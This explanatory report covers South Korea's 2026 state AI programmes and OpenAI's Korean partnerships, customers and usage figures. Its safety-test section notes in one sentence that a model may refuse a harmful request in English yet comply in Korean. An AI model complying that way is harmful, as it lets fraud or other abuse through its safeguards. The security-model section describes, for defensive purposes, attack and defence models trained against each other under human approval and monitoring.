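Four teams took part in the second round, which ended in August 2026. They were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and two start-ups, Upstage and Motif Technologies. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. Most of the benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as programming, scientific reasoning and handling long texts. The full results are in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

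| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X-K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-Exaone 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that its model had done poorly on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. The user scores were decisive, since without them Motif would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage.

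The ministry had reason to look beyond benchmarks, because a developer can tune a model to do well on a particular test. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reports that, before the result, one official said the ministry was checking for this. The ministry had also discussed the criteria with the teams beforehand, and none objected to the final version. But the programme is supposed to catch up with foreign models, and an awkward model is probably easier to improve than a weak one. Ryu later admitted that the contest had left eliminated companies with a stigma and caused public controversy.

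### The distance to the frontier

In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's public model, 65 points on its index. In August, Motif 3 had scored 18 points lower, and Upstage's model, the best of those still in the competition, had scored 28 points lower. The comparison is approximate because the Korean teams have kept training their models and Artificial Analysis occasionally updates the index.

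Part of the gap comes from computing power. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July that Korean developers were receiving support equivalent to about 500 to 735 processors (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He estimated that a model like Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors, costing about 3.5 trillion won. The state was already buying about 10,000 advanced processors in 2026 for 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*), but they were meant for the whole Korean AI industry.

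The two teams left after the third round are to get 1,000 processors each throughout 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, expected the ministry to choose them by the end of 2026, while 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*, gives the date as February 2027. Bae estimates that even the winners would have a tenth of what they need.

### A larger bet on one project

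The government therefore proposed a separate frontier AI project for 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including about 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. The data budget should pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality text and other material, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Private investors would have to match the government's money, and the government would take shares so that the public receives part of any profit.

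Ryu said the companies in the competition had asked for this change. They told the ministry that dividing processors among rivals would not close the gap, and that a frontier model needed all the processors in one place. The drawback is that the government has to choose a company before anyone has built the model.

Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving the project to the competition's two finalists, but switched to an open call because a jump from 1,000 processors to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 11 trillion to come from private investors, and asked whether the government would press companies to contribute, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. Bae replied that the structure was still undecided.

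In a November speech, President Lee called a Korean frontier model a national strategic asset and asked lawmakers to pass the budget by 2 December (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the investment recipients around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Training is unlikely to begin before then, and the American models will have improved by the time it ends.

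Ryu said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and aimed for a model close to the best Chinese ones, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, describes a more ambitious goal of overtaking the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so South Korea could have Chinese models of this quality without spending 4.7 trillion won. Bae responds that China might stop releasing them, as American companies have increasingly done. A downloaded copy would keep working but would fall behind within months if no newer version followed. The money would therefore mainly buy South Korea the ability to keep improving a model that no foreign government can withhold. That ability matters more for defence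 and network security than for tasks such as writing office emails.

### The security model

Bae announced the security model on 16 July, a few weeks after the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Park reports that this brief ban exposed the risk of relying on foreign technology for national cyber defence. South Korea had also not been part of Project Glasswing at the start of spring. Bae said frontier models were "almost like nuclear weapons" and expected governments to tighten their control over them.

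The plan was to fine-tune existing Korean models, or train them further, on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Bae promised to begin using the result in the public sector before the end of 2026, but the ministry's call for applications on 22 July scheduled the final evaluation for July 2027 (방, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*).

The government's contribution is small. It lends the winning team 256 Nvidia B200 processors for ten months, worth 20 to 30 billion won. LG, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, the cloud business of South Korea's largest search company, each prepared a bid, according to 최 (2026), in *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?*. The LG companies ended up on a team led by Naver Cloud. Naver is adding 4,000 of its own processors, nearly 16 times as many as the government lends, at a value of about 200 billion won, according to 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로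 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*. Naver's processors may be a different type.

The team has about 30 members, including security companies, universities and public bodies. It started work in September. The first evaluation is due in February 2027, followed by field trials in June, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*. On this schedule, Bae's promise for 2026 could already not be met. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, hoped to give a demonstration by the end of the year, before the model was finished.

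LG CNS helps manage the project and prepares much of the training data. It plans to develop an attack model and a defence model and set them against each other. When one finds an attack that the other missed, the developers use the case for further training. A person would have to approve any high-risk action, and the models would run in a closed test environment with separate monitoring, according to 서 (2026), in *[인터뷰] LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표*.

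The company also wants to make a smaller version for public bodies and banks that can't use an outside cloud. This could be the project's biggest advantage over OpenAI's cyber models. A ministry could search its secret source code for flaws without sending the code abroad, and no foreign company could see the results or cut off the ministry's access to the model. But LG CNS wants to test the model in telecommunications first and is only considering public bodies and finance after that, which reverses the order Bae had announced.

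### Doubts about the security model

Jeon Eun-sook, who runs LG CNS's security business, said the goal was to reach 100% of the performance of global models. Jeon had heard people ask why South Korea should build its own model when it could use Mythos. According to 남 (2026), in *해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*, the answer was that export controls on new models keep recurring and a country can't leave its cyber defence entirely to others.

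Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, said the project had to choose between using a Korean foundation model and building a security AI that could compete with the world's best, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*. These goals can conflict. If cyber skills are a by-product of general progress, as Britain's AI Security Institute thinks, fine-tuning can add knowledge of Korean software and known attacks, but it can't fully make up for a weaker base model. LG's original bid relied on its Exaone model, whose latest version had the lowest index score of the four in August.

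Good data might narrow the gap, and the members own a lot of it. Security companies have collected information about attacks for years, but sharing it could help create a product that competes with their own. 박 therefore wants clear rules on how members may use the finished model and divide the revenue. LG CNS says it will rely mainly on its own data and use customers' data only with their consent, which protects customers but leaves less training data.

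The project could be useful even if it fell well short of Jeon's goal. In June, some weaker models matched Fable 5 on simple flaws. A Korean model as good as those could check domestic software that foreign developers rarely look at, and South Korea could keep using it if Washington imposed another ban. For the hardest flaws, South Korea would probably still want OpenAI's or Anthropic's models when it could get them.

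### A free chatbot for everyone

The third project, AI for All, is meant to give every resident a general chatbot and an assistant for public services. The assistant should tell people which services they are entitled to, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf. Basic functions are free and unlimited, though operators may show advertisements or charge for special features, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

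The ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants in August. Their leaders are SK Telecom, its rival KT, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the groups share 512 B200 processors in 2026.

On 2 December the companies were still carrying out final reviews before the service's launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Bae said its quality would match that of global companies' services. The government claimed more precisely that it reaches 90% of the performance of paid versions, according to 송 (2026) in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. On the Intelligence Index, SK Telecom's model scored a little over half as high as Fable 5.2. Both figures could be right,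 because most people ask a chatbot for much easier things than the index tests.

The 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won for AI for All, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 processors and serve 10 million people a day, a fifth of the population. Each processor would have 5,000 daily users. If each user sent ten requests a day, the processor would have to answer one every 1.7 seconds on average over 24 hours. A processor can work on many short requests at once, so this may be enough for a chatbot. An assistant that spends several minutes filling in a form needs far more computing time, and unlimited use could become expensive if the service is popular.

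Korean models must account for at least half of each service, and at least 30% has to come from models made by other Korean companies. Operators may use foreign models for functions that Korean ones can't handle well, such as difficult reasoning. This should give users a better product, but even the national chatbot may depend on foreign companies for its hardest tasks.

Getting people to use the chatbot will be a separate challenge. The government is considering vouchers and a "data dividend", partly to help the services attract users, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). It may also replace an operator that attracts very few users. Haggard (2026) points out in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that a government can provide access simply by deciding to. South Korea still has to build the capacity to judge how AI affects hiring, credit and public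 services.

### What foreign partnerships have done for Korean AI

So far, foreign companies have strengthened Korean AI most clearly as rivals and as suppliers who might withdraw access. Ryu said that the preview of Mythos in April had moved global competition into a completely different phase, and LG CNS began preparing a security model that same month. The American restrictions in June then gave the government a strong argument for spending more. MSIT's proposed AI budget for 2027 is 84% larger than its 2026 budget. None of this influence required a partnership, whereas OpenAI's dual-track strategy assumes that Korean organisations learn skills from a foreign partner and then use them to improve domestic models.

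For skills to spread as OpenAI predicts, the people who work with its models would also have to work on Korean ones, or at least advise those who do. In security, the obvious candidates are KISA and Samsung SDS, since OpenAI chose both for its cyber programme. 박 names eight members of the security project and neither is among them, although the full list is longer. Samsung SDS has a part in both tracks because it also helps supply the state's new processors, but a company learns little about training a model from buying and running processors.

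SK Telecom's MoU with OpenAI can hardly explain the company's win in the second round of the national competition. They signed it in October 2025, ten months before the win, but it is mainly about a data centre that nobody has started building. Both start-ups scored higher than SK Telecom on the Intelligence Index.

The worry that foreign companies take customers Korean developers need has more support, though the evidence is indirect. ChatGPT had millions of regular users in South Korea more than a year before the national chatbot was due. 박 also reports that foreign security companies are pushing harder into the Korean market. Neither fact shows how many of these customers would otherwise have chosen a Korean product. Many might have used no AI at all, and some may now be more willing to try a Korean service because they learned what a chatbot can do by using ChatGPT.

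The loss of engineers would be easier to measure. The ministry could track the people who worked on the models it funded and record how many left for foreign companies, how many came back and what they did next. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Seoul, so Korean engineers no longer have to emigrate to work for either company.

South Korea's security model, chatbot and frontier project also depend on foreign hardware, because all three use Nvidia processors. This is a less immediate risk than depending on a foreign model, which a government order can cut off at once, as in June. If the United States limited chip exports, existing processors would keep working, so the limit would slow development of the next Korean model without disabling the current one.

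OpenAI says it welcomes the Korean projects. In September, a reporter asked Kim Kyunghoon, who heads its Korean office, whether the state's models would compete with OpenAI's. Kim answered that the market was young and growing fast, and that customers needed a choice of models at different prices, including domestic ones. Kim also said that state investment would build up the country's AI industry, supply chain and, above all, skilled workers, which Kim expected to help OpenAI in the long run, as 안 reported.

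Kim is probably right that OpenAI would benefit, because more Korean engineers who understand AI means more people who can build products on its models and more whom it can hire. But if OpenAI hires an engineer who learned to train models on state-funded processors, the Korean team loses that engineer. Kim's argument explains why OpenAI has little reason to oppose the Korean projects, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's partnerships contribute to them.

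## OpenAI's customers and public-sector agreements in South Korea

In May and June 2026, OpenAI signed memorandums with three South Korean public bodies: K-water, the Korea Technology Finance Corporation and the AI Safety Institute. By early December, none of them appeared to have published results. OpenAI had more success with customers. Samsung Electronics and Seoul National University were using ChatGPT on a large scale, and almost 19 million people in South Korea used its mobile app each month. But by then Koreans were spending more by card on Anthropic's products than on OpenAI's.

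### Floods and water management

K-water runs dams and water treatment plants across the country. Under their memorandum of 26 May, K-water and OpenAI are to expand the use of AI in water management, adapt generative AI to K-water's needs, jointly research floods and other water disasters, and sell the resulting technology abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Water Resources Corporation and OpenAI Join Forces*. Financial News describes the expansion only as a joint review of how K-water could use AI. Neither report mentions a budget, a deadline or a dam where the work would start.

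K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI on 24 October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its economic blueprint. The collaboration initially included language models for the water industry, tools for forecasting climate risks and a framework for plants that run themselves, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). After seven months of talks, the two signed another statement of intent.

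K-water plans to use its own foundation model in South Korea to keep control of its data there. It hopes to sell its technology through OpenAI's projects with other countries. This is one of the clearest Korean examples of the dual-track strategy, although the blueprint did not suggest dividing the work by market, as K-water does.

Since May, K-water has turned to other partners for similar work. In June, the Korean company MakinaRocks took on a project to add generative AI to the system that runs 44 water treatment plants, ZDNet Korea reported. In October, K-water signed another contract with Microsoft, to reduce leaks in the Seoul area and clean up a river in Busan, according to 김 (2026) in *수자원공사, MS와 물관리 협력 확대…수도권 누수 줄이고 부산 하천 정화*. In November, it agreed with the telecoms company KT to pursue the use of AI at dams and treatment plants and to look for business abroad, according to 조 (2026)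 in *KT·수자원공사, 댐·정수장에 피지컬 AI 도입 추진*. The KT agreement overlaps with at least two of the four areas in OpenAI's memorandum.

K-water has a new president, Yang Seung-jo, who took office on 13 November and made water for new chip plants the top priority, according to Seoul Shinmun. The memorandum with OpenAI may have lost its main supporter, because the president who signed it has left.

The treatment plants' closed network may matter more, because it prevents their control systems from reaching OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still help with work outside the control room, such as research on flood forecasts.

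### Assessing start-ups' technology

The Korea Technology Finance Corporation (KOTEC) guarantees bank loans for companies that have promising technology but little property to offer as security, so its staff have to judge unfamiliar inventions. In their memorandum, also dated 26 May, KOTEC and OpenAI agreed to support Korean AI start-ups, partly by building an AI system for evaluating technology. The Financial News report does not explain what the system would do. The system could plausibly read patents and business plans and draft an assessment for a person to check.

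KOTEC could test such a system fairly easily because it knows which of the companies it backed later failed. It could give the model only the documents its staff had at the time and compare the model's ratings with theirs. But the model's training data may include reports of a company's failure, so a fair test would need companies whose outcomes became known only after the model was trained.

KOTEC would also have to watch for a conflict of interest, because OpenAI sells its models to start-ups and competes with some of them. An evaluation system built on its technology should not favour OpenAI's customers over a rival's. KOTEC could check this by changing only the supplier's name in an application. There seem to be no public reports of a pilot.

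### Safety tests in Korean

The AI Safety Institute's memorandum of 17 June covers methods for testing AI models. 박 reported that the institute and OpenAI are to share what they know about evaluating high-risk uses and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) calls this a security partnership, but the memorandum is separate from the cyber programme that KISA joined.

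Translating English tests would not be enough. Many South Korean tenants, for example, pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and criminals try to steal these deposits. A test written for American users would probably not check whether a model helps with this kind of fraud. A model may also refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Korean.

박 expects the agreement to help with the AI Basic Act as well. The Act places certain transparency duties on developers whose models used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training. If 10,000 processors each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the threshold in about 116 days:

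10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

In June no model had to meet these duties. Officials cannot count the operations from outside, so they need figures from the developer, but the reported terms do not require OpenAI to provide them.

OpenAI had already signed similar agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The British institute has published test results for OpenAI's models, an example of what such a partnership can produce. But the reports on the Korean memorandum do not mention pre-release access to models, and the two sides left the details to a later working-level meeting. They do not appear to have published a joint test.

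### Seoul National University

OpenAI's main Korean example in education is Seoul National University. Nearly 50,000 students and staff there use ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for research and administrative work, according to the Korea Times. The number is so large that it may include everyone with an account, not only regular users. OpenAI presented the university as a success in September, but press reports of its remarks don't include a price, a contract length, or evidence that students learn more or researchers work faster.

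### Growth figures without a starting number

OpenAI has published several impressive figures about its Korean business, but each lacks a number that would show how large the business is.

| When | What OpenAI reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Weekly Codex users up tenfold since the start of the year | Users in January |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise users up about 28-fold in a year | Users a year earlier |
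| September 2026 | Users of ChatGPT Work and Codex up 14-fold since 1 March | Users in March |
| September 2026 | Work and Codex produced 64% of Korean users' output tokens in August | Total tokens and number of users |
| October 2026 | South Korea third in the world for weekly users of Dots, an AI agent | Number of users |

The last figure comes from *김경훈 오픈AI코리아 대표 "한국, AI 에이전트 '닷츠' 이용자 세계 3위* (김, 2026). ChatGPT Enterprise is the version for large organisations, and ChatGPT Work carries out office tasks.

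A 28-fold increase could mean growth from 1,000 users to 28,000 or from 10,000 to 280,000. The starting number was probably low, because OpenAI opened its Seoul office only in September 2025. Kim Kyunghoon explained in 안 (2026), *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어*, that Korean companies that wanted the product before then had to contact headquarters. From a small base, one customer can account for nearly all the growth. If there were 4,000 users in 2025, for example, one employer adding 108,000 accounts would produce a 28-fold increase by itself.

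Kim also said the total number of ChatGPT users in South Korea had grown by 35% in the same year, so some of the new Enterprise users may have moved from personal accounts to their employers' accounts.

The share of tokens is also hard to interpret, because an AI agent writes far more text than a chatbot as it produces code, checks it and tries again. If an average agent task takes 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot answer, agents could produce 64% of all tokens while handling less than 2% of requests. The real ratio is not public, but the 64% mostly reflects how much computing work OpenAI does for these users, which matters because the company is short of processors.

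### What independent figures show

Both the starting and the current numbers come from Mobile Index, a Korean app-tracking service. The table combines its estimates of app use, reported in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026), with its estimates of card payments, reported in *앤트로픽, 韓 AI 유료 시장서 두각…카드 결제액 오픈AI 1.5배* (이, 2026).

| October 2026 | OpenAI (ChatGPT app) | Anthropic (Claude app) |
|---|---|---|
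| Monthly app users | 18.76 million | 2.1 million |
| App users a year earlier | 13.05 million | 0.14 million |
| Time per user in the month | 163 minutes | 111 minutes |
| People paying by card | 788,000 | 684,000 |
| Card payments | 70.9 billion won | 108.6 billion won |
| Payment per payer | 90,000 won | 159,000 won |

ChatGPT's app gained 5.7 million users over the year, while Claude's gained about 2 million. Claude's app grew faster in relative terms, with 15 times as many users as a year earlier, compared with 1.4 times for ChatGPT's.

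The user numbers exclude people who use the services in a web browser. This may partly explain why OpenAI claimed about 17 million regular users in October 2025, when Mobile Index counted 13 million. Independent estimates also differ. For September 2026, WiseApp Retail estimated that ChatGPT had 24.7 million monthly users, while Mobile Index estimated about 18 million. OpenAI's claim of 35% growth is plausible, since Mobile Index found 44% growth in app users over a slightly different period.

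The payment figures are estimates from a sample covering 20% to 23% of card payments by people and companies, and they exclude other payment methods. A large company may pay for thousands of accounts by bank transfer, so the figures could miss much of OpenAI's business with customers like Samsung. The figures show that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in a large part of the market, where it first moved ahead in March, but not that it earns more in South Korea overall.

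### OpenAI's commercial position

Anthropic's lead in card payments probably comes from people who use Claude for work. Claude's daily app users fall by 18% at weekends, twice the drop for ChatGPT, and 이 reports that 61% of social media mentions of Claude concern work. Three in four Claude users also use ChatGPT. Many Koreans seem to add Claude for demanding tasks while keeping ChatGPT, so OpenAI has more users but receives less in card payments than Anthropic.

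OpenAI is trying to make money from this audience. It has about one customer paying by card for every 24 users of its app, and in September it planned to expand its advertising partnerships in South Korea. It also wants large companies to use ChatGPT as a platform for research, programming and automation, not only as an assistant, according to 김 (2026), in *오픈AI "챗GPT, 韓 '업무 도구' 자리 굳혀…엔터프라이즈 이용자 28배↑*.

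Samsung Electronics is the customer OpenAI mentions most readily. Kim called its ChatGPT deployment, used by staff in research, marketing, overseas sales and production management, one of the largest in the world. OpenAI also deals with the Samsung group over memory chips, data centres and cyber models, so it has reasons beyond subscription fees to maintain the relationship. Samsung could use its position as a customer in chip negotiations, although there is no public evidence that it has.

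Use of Google's Gemini is harder to measure, because Koreans can reach it through the ordinary Google app as well as Gemini's own app. Gemini's own app had about 205,000 new installations in August, behind Claude with 287,000 and ChatGPT with 647,000, according to *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는* (주, 2026). On iPhones, Claude also earned more than Gemini in the first five months of the year, though less than ChatGPT, according to *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격* (정, 2026).

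Korean companies have had mixed results. SK Telecom's assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), lost 42.5% of its monthly users in a year and had about 1.07 million in October. The search company Naver has been much better at keeping its users. In September, 16.46 million people used both Naver and ChatGPT, about nine in ten of ChatGPT's app users that month. 변 (2026) suggests in *AI로 묻고 검색으로 확인…챗GPT 이용자 네이버·구글 교차 이용 급증했다* that people ask the chatbot first and then check its answer with a search engine.

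OpenAI has put more effort than Anthropic into relations with the South Korean government. Its Korean policy chief, Ko Gi-seok, previously worked for the foreign ministry and the presidential office. Anthropic had no one in a comparable job when South Korea joined OpenAI's cyber programme in May, DigitalToday reported. This may help explain why OpenAI signed so many memorandums that spring. An OpenAI official told DigitalToday that South Korea was a "top-priority partner", mentioning the supply chain and Stargate as well as the market.

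### Lee Sang-hyun's case for using AI

Lee Sang-hyun, OpenAI's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, signed the AI Safety Institute's memorandum for the company. In a speech to a Korean academic society for IT services on 25 November, Lee argued that the gains from a new technology go mostly to those who apply it well, not those who invent it. According to ZDNet Korea, Lee gave the example of Netscape, which made an early web browser and disappeared, while Google built a search business on the web and survived. Lee also said that factories gained little from electric motors for about 30 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

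Lee was more cautious about quick gains than the blueprint, saying that 95% of corporate trials of generative AI had not yet affected profits. The few successful companies had worked with specialist partners, built AI into existing work and put the department using it in charge instead of the IT department. Lee also said that nobody can tell from a task's description whether AI will do it well, so each workplace has to test it and needs people who can spot convincing but wrong answers.

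The speech also covered the risk to jobs, on which the blueprint had made no recommendation. According to an August 2026 Bank of Korea report that Lee cited, South Korea lost 285,000 jobs for young people in four years, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs. Lee attributed the gap to companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. Hiring fewer beginners is a serious problem for Lee's own advice, because it will later leave companies with fewer experienced people to check the AI's work.

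Lee's account of history suits OpenAI's business. If the value lies in using AI, South Korea has less reason to spend trillions of won on a frontier model and more reason to subscribe to an existing one. The smartphone is a poor example for this argument, since Apple made the phone that started the smartphone boom and has earned enormous profits from it. Google also later made its own browser and phone software. Korean companies can profit from applying foreign AI, as Lee says, but its makers may still take a large share and set the terms.

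### How closely the agreements follow the blueprint

The blueprint's industrial proposals emphasized exporters and small firms. Samsung, which uses ChatGPT, is an exporter, but a company of its size needed little help to adopt AI. KOTEC could reach many smaller companies, but its memorandum covers AI start-ups, and the blueprint's greater concern was ordinary small manufacturers. Lee returned to a related problem in November, noting that in 2022 software companies outside the Seoul area had only 12.9% of the revenue of those inside it. None of the three memorandums sets a target for regions outside the Seoul area.

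In education, OpenAI has a large customer in the country's most prestigious university, in Seoul, but no comparable agreement with schools. The university's students are among those least affected by the gap in private tuition that the blueprint was meant to narrow. The university could still produce useful evidence by comparing results in courses that use ChatGPT with those in similar courses that do not, and it has enough students to do so.

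The public-service agreements follow the blueprint's method more closely than its priorities. OpenAI had advised starting in a few fields and learning from foreign partners, and Korean staff could learn useful skills from the safety institute's exchange of testing methods. But water management was not one of the blueprint's three main fields, and none of the memorandums concerns hospitals, which were one of the three. An agreement with a provincial education office or a public hospital that set a budget and a date for publishing results would do more to carry out the blueprint than another general memorandum with a national body.
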